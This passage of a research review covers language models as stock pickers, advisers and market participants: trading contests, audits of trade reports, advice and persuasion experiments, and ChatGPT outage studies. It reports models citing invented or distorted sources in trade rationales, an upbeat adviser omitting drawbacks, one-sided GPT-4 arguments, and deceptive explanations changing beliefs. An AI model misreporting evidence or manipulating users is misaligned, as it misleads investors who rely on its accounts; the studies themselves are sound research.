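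The same researchers ran a live contest with simulated money from 19 November 2025 to 9 January 2026. DeepSeek-V3 gained 14.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.7% and GPT-5 lost 1.0%, while an S&P 500 fund gained about 4.3%. The researchers blame the weak results on "consensus bias", a tendency to repeat views that prices already reflect. This fits the popularity explanation well, but they inferred it from reading the models' decisions afterwards and didn't test it. It also doesn't explain why DeepSeek did so well despite similar training. The contest lasted only seven weeks, so luck could account for the whole ranking.

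### Checking each trade against its evidence

In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) made the most careful check of the reasons models gave for their trading decisions. They gave each of 13 models a simulated account of 1 million yuan and let it trade shares in ten companies on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's market for technology firms, from 2 March to 30 June 2026. Three times a day, every model could consult the same prices, news and company announcements. Each time, it could trade or do nothing, but it had to submit a report explaining its decision.

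Two of the checks concern the evidence. One is for invented or distorted sources and sources that contradict the trade, and the other is for important facts that the report left out. Suppose an agent buys shares in Brindle because an article reports a 10% rise in sales, but the same article mentions that Brindle's biggest customer is leaving. The agent's report fails if it omits the customer's departure, but passes if it mentions the departure and explains why the shares are still worth buying, even if the reviewers would not have bought them.

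To avoid hindsight, the reviewers listed the important facts using only material available at the time, before they saw the model's report or its trade. Two of the authors labelled the trades independently and agreed on about 96% of the labels. Two outside professionals helped settle the rest. Other checks covered whether the report matched the order that went through, whether the agent kept accurate track of its holdings, and whether it could explain why its view had changed.

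The reviewers examined 1,070 occasions when a model traded and found at least one gap on 73% of them, meaning a definite fault or something the records could not confirm. Evidence was the main weakness, with gaps on 67% of the occasions, nearly all of them definite faults. One report described a forecast profit as already earned. Another presented a share's trading volume as proof that money was flowing into it.

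The standard is strict, since leaving out a single important fact counts as a gap. Liu and colleagues also didn't audit any human traders, whose notes might do no better, so the 73% figure can't show that models reason worse than people. The checks also don't establish that the explanations were faithful.

The latest models seem close to solving the bookkeeping problem, but have improved more slowly at weighing all the relevant evidence. Liu and colleagues later ran GPT-6 Sol on the same market data. It made no mistakes in reporting its orders or holdings, but 41 of its 96 trades (43%) had evidence gaps. GPT-5.2 had such gaps on 49% of the occasions when it traded. In a smaller test of ten decisions each, GPT-5.6 Sol had gaps in five and GPT-6 Astra in two.

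### What happened without the flawed trades

If sound reasons lead to profits, the models with the fewest gaps should have earned the most. They didn't:

| Model | Trading occasions with a gap | Return | Return without trades that had evidence gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | −1.4% | −3.3% |
| Qwen3 Max | 59% | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | −3.6% | 1.9% |
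| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77% | 7.5% | 36.2% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 85% | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 6.0% | 10.7% |

Across the 12 models that traded, the correlation between gaps and returns is about 0.2. Models with more gaps tended to earn slightly more, but 12 results are too few to establish a link. Holding equal amounts of all ten shares would have returned 1.7%.

For the last column, Liu and colleagues replayed the trading history without the trades that had evidence gaps, and the average return rose by 8.9 percentage points. As a control, they removed the same numbers of purchases and sales from each model at random, 1,000 times. Random removal raised the average return by 5.3 points, and 95% of the random results fell between −0.1 and 11.3. The gain from removing the flawed trades is well inside that range, so it is not strong evidence that bad reasons reduced returns.

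Deleting trades at random probably helped because about two-thirds of the deleted trades were sales. Without those sales, the accounts held shares for longer, and some of the shares kept rising. In one extreme example, removing GPT-6 Sol's 41 flawed trades raised its return from 4.9% to 38.3%, but 28 of the 41 were sales, and removing those sales also stopped 22 later orders from going through. When the researchers removed only the trades with definite faults, a single chip company, Montage Technology, accounted for more than the entire gain. GPT-6 Sol's reasons for selling Montage may have been poor, but keeping the shares for any reason would have helped its account just as much.

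One result suggests that the audit picked out worse trades. Removing them improved the ratio of yearly return to the largest fall in the account's value by more than nearly all random removals did, even after adjusting for the number of comparisons. The more widely used Sharpe ratio didn't pass the same test. Each model had only one trading run, in ten shares over four months, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

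### A ranking that worked only at the top

The strongest returns come from a trial that didn't examine the model's reasoning. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) had an unnamed leading American chatbot search the web every night and rate each company in the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large American companies, from −5 to +5. From April 2025 to January 2026, a simulated portfolio of the 20 highest-rated shares, updated every morning, gained about 50%, while the index gained about 26%.

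Chen and Pu adjust for six standard factors, including momentum, and report an abnormal return of 0.184% a day in the text but 0.334% in the tables. The draft is marked preliminary, and the two figures probably come from different versions of the data. Both are statistically significant and very large, since even the smaller adds up to about 46% over a year.

The rest of the ranking contained almost no information. When Chen and Pu divided the companies into 50 groups of about 20, the abnormal return faded to nearly zero by around the hundredth place. The shares at the bottom did no worse than the market. This is strange because a model that could value companies ought to identify some overpriced ones. Chen and Pu suggest, but haven't tested, that good news is clear and consistent online, while companies play down bad news and enthusiasts on social media urge people to buy anyway.

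The ratings' performance also depended on how far ahead the model was asked to look. Ratings for the next day worked best, and the top 20 for the next three months earned no significant abnormal return. There were fewer days of data for the longer period, but a valuation should be more useful over months than overnight, because prices need time to move towards what a company is worth. The trial looks more like Lopez-Lira and Tang's test with news headlines, in which the strategy profited from other investors' slow reactions.

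Sentiment probably influenced the ratings. The prompt asked the model to assess the mood on social media, especially X, and the correlation between its sentiment score and its rating for the next day was 0.69. Good news would raise both, so this doesn't prove that the model based its ratings on social media sentiment. Company size alone doesn't explain the ratings, since their correlation with market value was only 0.16.

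An ordinary investor would struggle to repeat the result. The portfolio replaced 57% of its shares on an average day. If buying and selling a share cost 0.10% in total, trading costs would use up nearly a third of the smaller abnormal return. Chen and Pu estimate that they would use up less than a tenth, based on the narrow gap between buying and selling prices for such large companies. Asking the model for only one rating also adds noise. In a check on 30 companies, each rated about 350 times, a single rating had a correlation of 0.63 with the average of the repeated ratings.

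### What a profit can prove

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long a trial has to last. The information ratio is the average monthly excess return divided by how much that return typically varies from month to month (its standard deviation). If the months are independent, the t-value after n months is

t = information ratio × √n

A trial needs about (2 / monthly information ratio)² months to reach a t-value of 2, which is roughly the usual standard for significance in a long trial. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk's simple question had a ratio of 0.06. If that were its true level, distinguishing its advantage from luck would take about 1,100 months, or 93 years. The formula's ratio of 0.58 would require only 12 months, but a ratio measured over ten good months is probably too high. A professional with a monthly ratio of about 0.14 would generally be considered good, and would need about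 16 years.

No chatbot stays the same for that long. The versions changed repeatedly even during the ten-month Spanish trial, so by the time a model has a convincing record, nobody will be using it. Chen and Pu gathered evidence faster by testing many shares every day, but their results still come from a single stretch of market history, during which the index rose by about a quarter.

A long enough trading record could show that a model has an advantage, but not whether that advantage comes from valuing companies, reading news quickly or favouring momentum. The source affects how long the advantage is likely to last. A momentum strategy, for example, can lose heavily when a trend reverses.

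### What a bad reason predicts

Flawed reasoning doesn't predict a loss either. Suppose a chatbot recommends Brindle after mistakenly reading another company's accounts. If the market then rises by 10%, Brindle will probably rise too, and the buyer will make money. Before costs, someone who picks shares for meaningless reasons can expect to earn about the market return, with more risk if they hold only a few shares.

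The mistake leaves the buyer with no reason to expect anything better. If Brindle's free cash grows by only 4% a year, the buyer has paid $8.80 more than the share is worth, and a good first year doesn't change that. The buyer also can't tell when the case for the share has failed, because nothing in Brindle's next annual report could contradict an argument based on another company's accounts.

Random errors, such as a wrong sum that is as likely to favour a share as to count against it, mostly add noise. A consistent bias towards widely admired companies could do more damage by leading an investor to overpay repeatedly, because admiration tends to raise the price. None of these trials measured the two kinds of error separately.

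A better test would check the forecasts inside the reasoning as well as the share price. A chatbot that values Brindle at $53 is predicting 6% growth, and researchers could also ask it to predict next year's sales, profit margin and spending on factories. They could record these predictions for hundreds of companies and compare them with the companies' next accounts. Each company would then provide several results a year that depend much less on market sentiment, and it would be much easier to recognise a model that was right about the share price for the wrong reasons.

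## Experiments on whether people can tell good advice from bad

A flawed recommendation costs an investor money only if they act on it. Someone who asked about Brindle might ignore the chatbot's answer, or notice that nothing in it supports the growth rate. In experiments, researchers have given people AI advice and recorded what they chose or how they rated the advice. People often followed the advice at least partway, and the way an answer was written affected how they rated it. But few of the experiments compared clearly good advice with clearly bad advice, so there is less evidence on whether people can tell the two apart.

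### Sound and unsound suggestions

The most direct comparison of how people respond to human and AI advice is in the Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, which reports an online trial in which Canadian adults divided a hypothetical $20,000 between shares, bonds and cash. Participants saw a sound or unsound suggested split, attributed to a human adviser, an AI tool, or a human using an AI tool. They followed the human's suggestions and the AI's about equally closely. They stayed slightly closer to those from a human using AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

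The Ontario Securities Commission (2024) reported that participants followed sound advice more than unsound advice, which suggests that people have some ability to recognise bad advice. However, this ability was hard to measure. In the first round, the unsound advice put 20% of the money in cash, which was close to what participants tended to choose whatever advice they received, so they appeared to follow the unsound advice more closely. About three months later, the researchers collected new data with the same cash share in the sound and unsound advice, and added a group that received no advice.

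### A cheerful adviser and a careful one

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested whether people prefer the adviser that helps them most. They recruited 64 people at a university and kept the data from 60. Each participant played an invented investor, such as a cautious one who wanted steady dividends. A chatbot built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, interviewed the participant about the investor's preferences and then discussed four shares, one at a time.

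Participants then ranked the shares by how much they wanted to invest in each. The researchers compared this ranking with one based on a financial expert's scores, which reflected how many of the investor's three main preferences each share met. Random rankings would have an average correlation of 0 with the expert's. Identical rankings of four shares would have a correlation of 1, and swapping two neighbouring shares would reduce it to 0.8.

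In one part of the study, 31 participants used both an "extroverted" and a "conscientious" version of the adviser:

| | Extroverted | Conscientious |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the expert's ranking | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Willingness to use the adviser (1–7) | 5.46 | 4.89 |
| Overall satisfaction (1–7) | 5.58 | 5.27 |

The paper concludes that participants were more satisfied with the extroverted adviser and trusted it more, although its advice was worse. Its data support only part of this conclusion. Across all 31 participants, only one of seven ratings differed significantly between the advisers, which was willingness to use the adviser. The gap in satisfaction could easily be due to chance (p = 0.179). Emotional trust was significantly higher only among participants whose preferences both advisers had recorded reasonably well.

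The claim that the advice was worse is also uncertain, because the paper reports no significance test for the gap between 0.12 and 0.26. A rough calculation suggests that the gap could be due to chance. The correlation between two random rankings of four items has a standard deviation of 0.58, so an average over about 30 people typically varies by 0.11, and the gap between two such averages typically varies by 0.15, slightly more than the observed gap of 0.14.

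Differences in the advisers' language make the result more plausible. The extroverted adviser used significantly more positive words, and the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain words. The researchers also read the conversations and found that the extroverted adviser tended to overlook serious drawbacks, so participants received different information as well as a different tone.

Another 29 participants compared an adviser that had their recorded preferences in its prompt with one that didn't. The personalised adviser led to better rankings (0.31 against 0.11), but participants gave the two almost the same score for understanding their needs (5.72 and 5.76). Both advisers had just interviewed them, so participants had reason to think that either one understood them, and the similar scores may not mean that they failed to notice good advice. They rated the personalised adviser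 higher for providing the financial knowledge they needed.

With personalisation, the correlation was 0.48 when the chatbot had correctly recorded more than half of the preferences in the interview, and −0.23 otherwise. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that a misinformed adviser steers people towards the wrong shares. But some participants had confused basic terms such as "growth" and "value" shares during the interview, and a person who misunderstood the profile would probably have ranked the shares badly with any adviser.

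### How far savers follow a recommendation

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an AI recommendation people adopt in their portfolios. They studied 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 whose workplace pensions let them choose their own investments. In 2024, the employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, saw an AI recommendation, and could then revise their choice. They could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won (roughly $20), depending on how their portfolio did in a simulation.

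Each participant saw one of two fixed recommendations. The aggressive one, from GPT-4 Turbo, put half the money into two high-risk products. The conservative one, from GPT-4o, put 10% into the same two products. Half the participants also saw a short paragraph explaining the recommendation.

The main measure is "pass-through", the share of the difference in advice that appears in the final portfolios. Suppose one recommendation puts 80% in shares and another puts 40%. If people who see the first end up with 65% on average and people who see the second end up with 50%, pass-through is 15 / 40 = 37.5%. With eleven products, the researchers gave every portfolio p a position on a line between the conservative recommendation C and the aggressive recommendation A:

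position = (A − C)·(p − C) / (A − C)·(A − C)

The dot means multiplying the two weights for each product and adding the results. The conservative recommendation has position 0 and the aggressive one has position 1. After adjusting for people's starting portfolios, the two groups' average final positions differed by 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43).

Most people partly followed the advice. Of the 400 participants, 81% changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation they had seen. On average, they went about halfway.

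The recommendation people saw affected how much risk they took. Portfolios chosen by people who saw the aggressive recommendation had an expected yearly return 1.2 percentage points higher, and volatility 2.1 points higher, than those chosen by people who saw the conservative one. Return relative to risk (the Sharpe ratio) didn't differ detectably. Both models had worked from the same product information, so a saver's risk depended partly on which model gave the advice. Advice from the same model also varied. GPT-4o gave its most common recommendation in response to only 16 of 100 identical requests.

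Neither recommendation was clearly wrong, so following either doesn't show poor judgement. Participants' answers to another question are better evidence of how well they judged the advice. When they compared their original portfolio with the recommendation, 27% believed that their own had both a higher expected return and a lower risk, but only 3% actually had such a portfolio. Those who were wrong about this moved about 14% of the way towards the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. Such overconfidence could protect people from bad advice, but it would also keep them from benefiting from good advice. However, the researchers asked the question after the final choice, so some participants may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

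People who only partly follow advice get less of its benefit and less of its harm. Choukhmane and colleagues found that following a chatbot's advice would move most of their survey respondents closer to standard recommendations, but people who followed it only halfway would gain less. When ChatGPT recommended portfolios for beating the market, it put 18–20% of the money into Nvidia. Someone with no Nvidia shares who moved halfway to such a portfolio would put in 9–10%, which would halve their loss if the share price fell.

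### Explanations and wrong answers

Explanations might help people recognise bad advice by giving them something to check. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions with known answers. They asked 320 people to judge whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Participants saw a few facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some received no explanation, while others received a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive one.

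People followed the predictions significantly more often when they came with a neutral explanation than when they came alone. Persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect. Extremely persuasive ones, with exaggerated and manipulative language, seemed to add less, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. None of the explanations detectably changed how accurate people's answers were or how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

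Although the model was usually right, relying on it more did not make people more accurate. A follow-up analysis suggests this was because they also relied on it more when it was wrong. Suppose a model is right in 70% of cases, and an explanation leads people to follow its right answers 3 percentage points more often and its wrong answers 7 points more often. The gain is 0.70 × 3 = 2.1 points and the loss is 0.30 × 7 = 2.1 points, so accuracy stays the same.

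The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. The experiment also had nothing to do with investing. Its task was easier than investing in one respect, because participants learned the right answer after each of the 20 cases and so had a chance to notice when the model was unreliable. Someone who buys Brindle on the assumption of 6% growth may have to wait years to find out whether that assumption was right.

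### Advice that reads like a planner's

That experiment mainly varied how forceful the explanations were. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) varied who the advice seemed to come from. They showed 285 American adults advice on decisions such as paying off credit card debt or holding too much of one company's stock. GPT-5.3 Instant wrote each piece of advice in a neutral "AI" style. The researchers then rewrote it by hand in the styles of a financial planner and an online community, keeping the main facts, figures and recommendation the same. A label above the advice gave the source that matched its style, a wrong source or no source.

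Although both versions recommended the same thing, participants rated the planner-style advice higher than the AI-style advice for clarity, reasoning and fit, by about a third of a standard deviation. They were also less worried that it was harmful or misleading, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. An "expert" label made people think the source knew more, and the researchers found no sign that this effect depended on the writing style.

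When participants ranked all three versions of the advice for another decision, 47% put the planner style first, 29% the community style and 24% the AI style. The planner style was just as popular with people who saw no labels (48%). Two-thirds of participants said clear reasoning had influenced their ranking, and only 7% mentioned the displayed source.

Preferring clear, measured advice is reasonable when all the advice is sound, and the researchers had checked that it was. The experiment therefore can't show whether a planner's style would help bad advice pass as good. It also recorded ratings and intentions, not financial choices. It does suggest that a chatbot could gain some of a planner's credibility just by writing like one. Participants did worry about harm, though, and worried more when a decision had larger consequences.

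### Arguments for an assigned side

A stronger test is whether people can resist a one-sided argument. For *Beyond Turing Test*, Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues (2024) recruited eight students with a background in finance and five finance professionals. The participants read a neutral summary of an unnamed company's conference call with analysts and predicted whether its share price would rise or fall over three trading days. They could then change their prediction after reading either a professional analyst's report or an analysis by GPT-4, which the researchers had told to argue for a rise or a fall.

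GPT-4's analyses changed 31% of the students' predictions and 25% of the professionals', while the analysts' reports changed 25% of the students' and 28% of the professionals'. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students found GPT-4 more convincing than the analysts (4.1 against 3.2 for its standard analyses), but the professionals rated the analysts higher (3.5 against 2.8). Experience may therefore help people judge the quality of an analysis, although five professionals are too few to be sure.

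It didn't protect their accuracy. Both groups were right about 61% of the time after reading the neutral summary. After the second document, the students were right 46% of the time and the professionals 45%. Each prediction was either "rise" or "fall", so every change turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. If people changed about 28% of their predictions and accuracy fell by 16 points, about 22 in every 100 went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right.

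This result is less damning for GPT-4 than it appears, because the accuracy figures combine its analyses with the analysts' reports. To save money, the researchers also used only the 75 cases in which the second document had changed a forecasting program's prediction, so the documents may have been unusually influential. Three-day price moves are also largely unpredictable, and an argument for a side chosen without regard to the evidence would tend to lower accuracy towards 50%, whether GPT-4 or an analyst wrote it.

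### Does style mislead people or make no difference?

Some of these experiments suggest that presentation can mislead people, while Choi and colleagues found no detectable effect from adding an explanation. The experiments changed different things:

| Experiment | What varied | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takayanagi and colleagues | The adviser's personality, which also affected what it stressed | The model and its information about the shares | People were more willing to use the extroverted adviser; their rankings may have been worse |
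| Choi and colleagues | Whether a short explanation accompanied the advice | The recommended portfolio | No detectable effect of the explanation |
| Marusich and colleagues | Whether there was an explanation, and how persuasive it was | The prediction | More reliance, but no detectable change in accuracy |
| Kapadia and colleagues | Writing style and source label | The recommendation | Better ratings for the planner style |
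| *Beyond Turing Test* | The side that GPT-4 argued, and how hard it promoted that side | The conference call | Many changed predictions |

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. In the pension experiment, pass-through was 41% with an explanation and 32% without. The difference of about 9 percentage points wasn't significant (p = 0.179), but the standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +22 points. The explanation may have had no effect or may have increased pass-through by more than half. A modest increase would fit the greater reliance that Marusich and colleagues found.

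There are also good reasons to expect a smaller effect in the pension experiment. Participants had already chosen a portfolio and could see every product's risk and past returns next to the recommendation. The explanation only described the logic behind numbers they already had. By contrast, the extroverted adviser and GPT-4's one-sided analyses could also influence which facts people thought about. If Brindle's biggest customer is leaving, whether the chatbot mentions that customer probably matters more than how enthusiastic it sounds.

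None of these experiments settles whether good writing makes people accept bad investment advice. That would require giving people sound and unsound recommendations, each with a plain and a polished explanation, and recording what they do with their money. The Ontario Securities Commission varied only the soundness of the advice, and Kapadia and colleagues varied only the writing. Most of the experiments also used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may give better advice, but they may also be more persuasive when they are wrong.

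### Conversations that corrected mistaken beliefs

Persuasion can also help investors. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) tested whether talking to GPT-4o could correct common misconceptions, such as the belief that past performance reliably predicts future returns. In three experiments, American adults rated their agreement with ten misconceptions from −100 to 100, without being told that the statements were wrong. Each person then talked to the chatbot about the misconception they agreed with most. The researchers had given the chatbot finance professors' arguments against that misconception.

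In the first experiment, agreement with the misconception fell by about 30 points more than agreement with a neutral statement that participants had also discussed with a chatbot. Among people who returned, the change lasted at least ten days. Average agreement ended near zero, so participants typically became unsure about the misconception rather than firmly disagreeing with it. This is a large effect for a short conversation, and a chatbot can have such conversations cheaply with millions of people.

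The second experiment showed that the instruction to correct people was essential. A chatbot with that instruction reduced agreement by about 49 points more than an unrelated task did. The researchers excluded 24% of this group, mainly for having too few relevant messages, but no more than 5% of any other group. Even if none of the excluded people had changed their minds, the reduction would have been about 37 points.

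A chatbot told only to discuss the misconception had no detectable effect on average, but it strengthened the belief in some people. Agreement rose by at least five points in 27.6% of people who used it, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task and about 20% of those who wrote down their own reasons. Part of the effect therefore probably came from thinking up arguments for a belief they already held. GPT-4o may also have reinforced the belief. When the researchers asked it to rate the misconceptions several times, its ratings were inconsistent and, on average, agreed with some of them.

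Ordinary use is probably closer to the discussion condition, because nobody has told the chatbot which of the user's beliefs is wrong. A current model may detect these misconceptions more reliably than GPT-4o did, but the experiments didn't test one.

In the third experiment, the chatbot adjusted the complexity of its arguments. Arguments at the participant's own level of financial knowledge reduced agreement by 54 points, and arguments well below that level reduced it by 26. But the researchers kept only 44% of the people assigned to the matched arguments, compared with 80% of those assigned to the simpler ones. If the excluded people hadn't changed their minds, the average reductions would have been about 24 and 21 points, so most of the advantage of matching could come from excluding more people from that group.

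All three experiments measured what people said they believed, not whether they later invested differently. Still, the results make it likely that a well-informed chatbot can talk people out of costly mistakes. In the first experiment, people with less financial knowledge changed their minds more and rated the chatbot as more credible. This helps them when the chatbot is right, since they have the most to learn, but they are also less able to notice when it is wrong.

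The chatbot's arguments were sound because finance professors had supplied the reasoning. Chatbots can also persuade people without such help. GPT-4 changed people's predictions even when the researchers had told it only which side to argue. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment outside finance in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. A chatbot could therefore use the same conversational skill to talk someone out of chasing last year's winners or to persuade them that Brindle's growth is certain.

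## Trading data: what investors' use of chatbots does to markets

Most of the experiments on advice used hypothetical money or asked only for ratings. Real trades are better evidence of what people do, but stock exchanges don't record whether a buyer consulted a chatbot, and researchers can rarely see the conversations. Several teams have therefore studied chatbot outages. If trading changes during an outage, investors were probably using the chatbot.

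### What an outage can reveal

Suppose investors usually trade 10,000 Brindle shares between 2 and 3 p.m. but trade only 9,400 during a chatbot outage at that hour. The 600-share difference is an estimate of how much trading depended on the chatbot. The estimate is sound only if the outage is unrelated to the market, the comparison days are otherwise similar, and investors really lose the chatbot's help.

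OpenAI's incident reports support the first assumption. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, identified the causes of 11 of 21 ChatGPT outages, including software bugs, database faults and power failures at a cloud provider's data centre. None was related to share prices. But a cloud failure can also interrupt other services that investors use. Barbopoulos, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Market Efficiency When Machines Access Information*, describe the cloud outages they studied as "bundled disruptions", so a drop in trading during one could have several causes.

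The choice of comparison days matters too. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 AI outages and compared it with records of cryptocurrency trading. During outages, forced sales of borrowers' collateral ran at 25% of their usual rate. But the figure was 75% for the 29 outages with a full set of comparison periods, with a confidence interval from 16% to about 300%. Forced sales come in bursts when prices move sharply, so a few turbulent comparison days can make an ordinary day look quiet.

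When one chatbot fails, investors may switch to another, in which case the outage understates the effect of chatbots on markets. According to LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, Lu, Xu and Vulicevic's *Do LLMs Make Markets More Efficient?* (2026) distinguishes severe outages at one provider from those that hit more than one of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It looks at how share prices reacted to company news from March 2023 to November 2025 when an outage lasted beyond the market's close. Joint failures leave users with fewer substitutes. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all failed at once on 3 September 2026, according to the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026).

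Traders may rely on AI even if their trading doesn't change during an outage. Blockchains record when traders release new trading programs and when existing programs trade. Wu found that on days with an eight-hour outage, about a third fewer traders than usual released new programs, but arbitrage programs already in operation traded as usual. These traders apparently used AI to write their software, not to decide on each trade.

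### Trading without ChatGPT

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) compares American share trading during and outside eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, reports that volume fell by roughly 6% during the outages, while Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, reports a fall of roughly 10%. Both articles come from the researchers' own university, and neither explains the difference. Even 6% is a lot for a product that was less than a year old. The sample contains many shares but only eight outages, so unusually quiet trading during one or two of them could have affected the result for every share.

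The details make ChatGPT's involvement more believable. Trading did not fall until about 30 minutes after an outage began, as expected if people used the chatbot for research and not to place orders. The drop was also larger for companies that had just released news or had more short-term institutional shareholders. Professionals therefore seem to have relied on ChatGPT at least as much as private investors did.

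In their 2024 working paper, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that during ChatGPT outages, trades moved prices less, returns varied less, and the bid-ask spread (the gap between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell a share) was narrower. They interpret this as a sign of less informed trading. A dealer who suspects that buyers of Brindle shares know something will charge more, and can charge less when such buyers are absent. If this is right, ChatGPT had been helping some investors find information. They also report that ChatGPT-assisted trading made prices reflect companies' fundamentals better in the long run.

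Chang, Dong, Martin and Zhou used AI to rate the tone of companies' calls with analysts. Renmin Business School's summary of their findings, *AI (ChatGPT) Democratization and Trading Inequality* (2025), reports that short sellers' trades matched these ratings before ChatGPT's release, while private investors' trades did not. Afterwards, private investors' trades matched the ratings more closely and short sellers' trades matched them less closely. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) adds that the match for private investors weakened during ChatGPT outages. According to Renmin Business School, the change had no measurable effect on how efficiently prices reflected information.

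### Why shared mistakes do not cancel

Following the same source can be a problem even if its advice is no worse than the investors' own judgment. Suppose Brindle is worth $40 and 100 investors each misjudge it by $10, with an equal chance of being too high or too low. If their mistakes are independent, they mostly cancel, and the average valuation is typically off by only $1 (10 / √100). If 50 of the investors instead use the same chatbot and all make the same $10 mistake, the average is typically off by about $5. With 10,000 independent investors, the typical error shrinks to 10 cents, but if half of them share a mistake, it stays at about $5.

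Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the general formula. If N investors make errors of variance σ², and the average correlation between any two investors' errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

As N grows, the first term disappears, leaving only the second. In the example, ρ is about 0.25, so the remaining error is √0.25 × $10 = $5.

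Herding means that many investors make the same trades because they follow each other or the same source. A chatbot could cause it without any of its users knowing what the others are doing.

### A test for herding

To look for this effect, Xiaoxue He compared trading in each share during ChatGPT outages, in five-minute intervals, with trading in the same share at the same time of day over the previous five trading days. The study used the 21 outages that overlapped with American trading hours in 2023 and 2024, which lasted 101 minutes on average. Trading records don't name private investors, but brokers often fill their orders off the exchange at a price better by a fraction of a cent, and that fraction identifies many of their trades. The final sample has about 1.56 million observations of 2,340 shares.

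| | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Private investors' trading volume | −5.6% |
| Number of private investors' trades | −6.3% |
| Price variation explained by the strongest common movement within an industry | from 20.8% to 14.1% |
| The same for the whole market | from 17.0% to 11.4% |
| How far a trade moves the price | −15% |
| Effective bid-ask spread | −4.4% |
| Company-specific volatility | −12.1% |
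| Industry-wide volatility | −20.6% |
| Market-wide volatility | −27.5% |

Shares moved together less when ChatGPT was down, and volatility fell most for the market as a whole. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike, so mistakes that would otherwise have cancelled out become a risk for the whole market. Cheng, Lin and Zhao saw narrower spreads during outages as a sign of fewer informed traders. Xiaoxue He treats them as an improvement, because private investors traded more against recent price moves, and buying when others are selling makes it easier for them to sell.

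The most direct test of herding found no evidence that ChatGPT pushes investors towards the same trades. If it did, their orders should be less one-sided without it. Instead they were more one-sided, though the change was not significant (t = 1.36). The balance between buying and selling did swing more from one interval to the next without ChatGPT.

The evidence that ChatGPT made investors overreact is mixed. Normally, when private investors sold heavily, the price fell further for a few minutes and then recovered over three to five days, which suggests that they had sold at too low a price. The recovery was weaker after sales made during outages, but at three days the difference was significant only at the 10% level. It was clearer (t = 2.79) for the part of the selling that earlier orders and price moves didn't explain. For purchases, the March 2026 paper reports no outage effect. In the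 results presented that June, however, shares bought during outages did significantly worse over the next three days (t = −2.79), so losing ChatGPT seems to have made buyers' trades worse.

The outages may have happened to fall in calmer hours than the comparison periods, which would be a simpler explanation for much of the table. In a calm market, people trade less, shares move together less and spreads narrow. This would also help explain the size of the effects, since a 6% drop in private investors' trades seems too small to reduce market-wide volatility by more than a quarter. Removing four outages near major economic announcements barely changed the trading results. But in a test that substituted the day before each outage, trading was also below normal, though not significantly (t = −1.34 for volume and −1.64 for the number of trades, compared with −2.30 and −2.40 for the real outages).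 The drop in trading is therefore better supported than the claim that ChatGPT increased risk for the whole market.

### What investors ask

A team that includes Wu Fan of the Chinese University of Hong Kong had access to more than 1.7 million stock-related questions from one of China's largest AI platforms. According to CUHK Business School's *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets*, users typically started with simple requests, such as for stock recommendations or the state of the market. About 40% asked only one question about stocks. The others tended to move on to financial statements, the effects of news and comparisons between competitors, and the chatbot seemed to help most with these.

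Users seldom asked for a summary of a company's filings, although language models do this well and a summary would show them the company's own figures. Many questions instead followed press coverage, increasing around earnings announcements and similar events, especially once these had made headlines. Users also reacted better to short, direct answers that gave an opinion than to long, complex ones.

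Shares tended to do better on days when the chatbot's answers about them were positive and users found those answers helpful. Wu Fan explains this by saying that AI "echoes existing market sentiment" and has no independent influence on trading, though users who trust an answer may act on it and push the price up. For example, if Brindle rises 4% in the morning, a chatbot that searches the web at noon will find positive articles and give a positive answer, which matches the day's return without having caused it. Same-day data can't rule out that answers also affect prices, but the data fit the idea that chatbots repeat popular opinion better than the idea that they foresee price moves.

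### Six readings of one headline

Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, found that chatbots often give different answers to the same question. If everyone received the same answer, herding would be hard to avoid. The researchers gave 2023 and 2024 headlines about American companies to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, Llama and Mistral. Each model rated the likely effect on the share price over the next day, week and month, both as good, bad or unknown and on a scale from 0 to 100. The standard deviation across models was between 12% and 39% of the average rating, depending on the measure and the period.

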